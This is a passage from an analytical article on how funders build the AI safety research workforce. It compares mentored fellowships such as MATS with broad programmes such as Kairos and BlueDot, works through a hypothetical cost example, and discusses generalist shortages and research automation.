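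If mentors' time is the main limit, a funder should ask how much good a programme does per hour of mentoring as well as per dollar. That favours choosing carefully whom to mentor. It counts against a large mentored programme such as SPAR unless SPAR can find mentors whom selective fellowships wouldn't use. SPAR does this to some extent by inviting graduate students to apply as mentors. Reading groups and online courses need far less of senior researchers' time, but their graduates will face the same shortage when they look for a fellowship or a job.

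### Using a course to improve a fellowship

A broad programme can make a selective one more valuable by showing its organisers how people work. In a hypothetical example, 20 of 2,000 potential researchers will eventually do the best work, and a fellowship has 100 places at $40,800 each. The funder then finds another $2.9 million, enough for either 70 more fellows or a course for all 2,000 people at $1,430 each. The example assumes that ratings of application forms have a correlation of 0.3 with later performance, and that the course raises this to 0.5 because the organisers can see how people think and whether they follow through.

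| Plan | Total cost | Fellows | How many of the best 20 get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship alone | $4.1 million | 100 | 3.8 |
| Larger fellowship | $6.9 million | 170 | 5.5 |
| Course for everyone, then the fellowship | $6.9 million | 100 | 7.2 |

In this example, the course is the better use of the extra money if it raises the correlation above about 0.41. It also requires fewer mentors, since the larger fellowship would need nearly 60 more at MATS's current ratio.

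A reading course may not improve prediction that much. A SPAR project probably would, but it uses more mentoring. The table also counts only who gets into the fellowship, and some of them would have done equally good work without it.

A course can also help by teaching people something useful and by attracting some who would never have applied for a fellowship. When people take several programmes in turn, each programme's value depends partly on the others.

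This works only if each programme passes on what it learns about a person to the next. Employers told MATS that the best evidence about a candidate came from having worked with them or from a trusted researcher's reference. Some suggested that every fellow should leave with a standard written evaluation of their judgement, speed, communication and independence. SPAR's mentors could write these evaluations too.

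Widening the first stage will also do little once a fellowship has many more good applicants than places, unless selectors can tell which of them are strongest. MATS may already have reached this point, as it made offers to fewer than 6% of applicants in summer 2026.

### What the main funder has done

Coefficient Giving has funded both strategies. Bergal's capacity-building team, which gave away more than $150 million in 2025, has 11 staff, about a third of Coefficient Giving's AI grantmakers. The $50 million in funding for Kairos in 2026 covers two years, or $25 million a year for mostly broad programmes. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures together gave MATS about $20 million in 2025, 96% of its cash gifts.

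That one year of support for MATS exceeds all recorded grants to SPARC, ESPR and the Atlas Fellowship combined, which total $16.7 million. The funder has therefore moved away from searching among school students, and now spends heavily on selecting adults and on the broad programmes where many of them start.

This pattern could mean that the funder believes the strategies complement each other, or that it couldn't tell which was better. The amounts aren't independent evidence that either strategy works. 80,000 Hours calls building the field one of the most important careers for reducing AI risk, even for people well suited to research, but 80,000 Hours is another of the team's grantees.

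Bergal goes further, arguing that many of the people safety research organisations are now hiring could do more good by starting or joining organisations that bring others into the field. Asked about this for the same post, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, said he didn't know how many of them had the ability to do this, but that those who did should strongly consider it.

Shlegeris also said that MATS and Redwood had represented two philosophies of how to get more technical safety research done. He thought it very unclear which had done better, though he called MATS at least competitive. He didn't explain the difference, but presumably he meant that Redwood employs a small team to do its own research, while MATS trains many people who then work elsewhere. His assessment is generous for the head of Redwood, but it's weak evidence on talent searches and broad programmes because both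 organisations are selective.

### From junior researchers to founders and generalists

By 2026, several organisations thought junior researchers were no longer the field's worst shortage. In *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* (April 2026), Kairos argued that the field most lacked generalists, meaning people who can run programmes, manage staff, make grants or start organisations. It counted about seven programmes for roles outside research, with around 300 fellows that year, compared with about 20 research fellowships that were expected to have 2,000 or more.

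Kairos described the same gap in job applications. It said that research jobs often attracted dozens of qualified applicants, while other jobs drew hundreds of applications but often five or fewer from people who met the basic requirements. These were anecdotes from organisations Kairos knew, and they appeared in a post announcing its new residency for generalists. Kairos said it wasn't claiming that generalists mattered more than researchers, only that they were harder to find.

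Kairos thought that additional researchers were bringing smaller returns, especially those outside the top 10%. If so, the earlier costs per entrant make broad programmes look more cost-effective than they are. If only the top tenth of BlueDot's redirected careers add much, each of those costs about $240,000, slightly more than the $204,000 for an added entrant from MATS. This comparison probably favours MATS, because it assumes that every added MATS entrant is in the top tenth.

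The shortage of generalists, however, gives broad programmes a new use, because someone who runs a student group has already organised events, recruited people and managed volunteers. One commenter on Kairos's post said their organisation had found many of its best people by watching which volunteers "got things done", and now held volunteer days partly for that purpose. An olympiad or coding test would not have identified these people. So far, few group organisers have moved into generalist work. Kairos said the vast majority of those in its Pathfinder programme still intended to become researchers.

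Neither strategy produces senior researchers quickly. A 17-year-old at SPARC and a student in a reading group are both many years from being able to supervise a team. For the next few years, funders will probably get more mentors by persuading experienced scientists to switch fields, as Arkose tried to do, or by helping people already in the field take on more junior staff.

### Training beginners when AI can do research

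If AI systems can soon do most of what a junior researcher does, a beginner may finish training just as the job disappears. Kairos thinks safety research could plausibly be automated sooner than most other work. Employers told MATS in late 2025 that they expected to need fewer junior people to carry out technical work within two to five years, and the start of that period is now only a year away.

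The organisations had already seen AI tools help experienced engineers more than beginners. Senior engineers could spot and correct badly designed code, while juniors often accepted it and someone had to rewrite it later. Most of the technical organisations expected people who could come up with new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the routine experiments.

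Kairos had also worried about this, and at first considered moving away from beginners altogether. It changed its mind after estimating that its best participants become useful in five to nine months, sooner than it had thought, and it is now putting more money into university groups.

The difference matters a great deal if time is short. If AI takes over a researcher's work three years from now (an assumed date), someone who needs two years to become useful contributes one year of work, while someone who needs seven months contributes about 2.4 years. If it happens in 18 months, the slower person contributes nothing and the faster one contributes 11 months.

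Kairos's estimate covers only its best participants, so it is a good defence of a broad programme that finds such people and moves them on quickly. It is a much weaker defence of training everyone else in the programme, and almost no defence of a camp whose students won't finish university for five years.

If the employers are right, judgement will also matter more and the ability to run experiments will matter less. That strengthens the case for concentrating on exceptional people but makes them harder to find. MATS's interviewees called this kind of judgement perhaps the hardest skill to teach, and said that three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who worked well only under close supervision.

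Funders should be careful about planning around these forecasts. MATS published a similar report on employers' needs in 2024. When a reader asked how well its predictions had held up, the reply was that nobody had formally checked, though the predictions seemed to have been right about the general direction.
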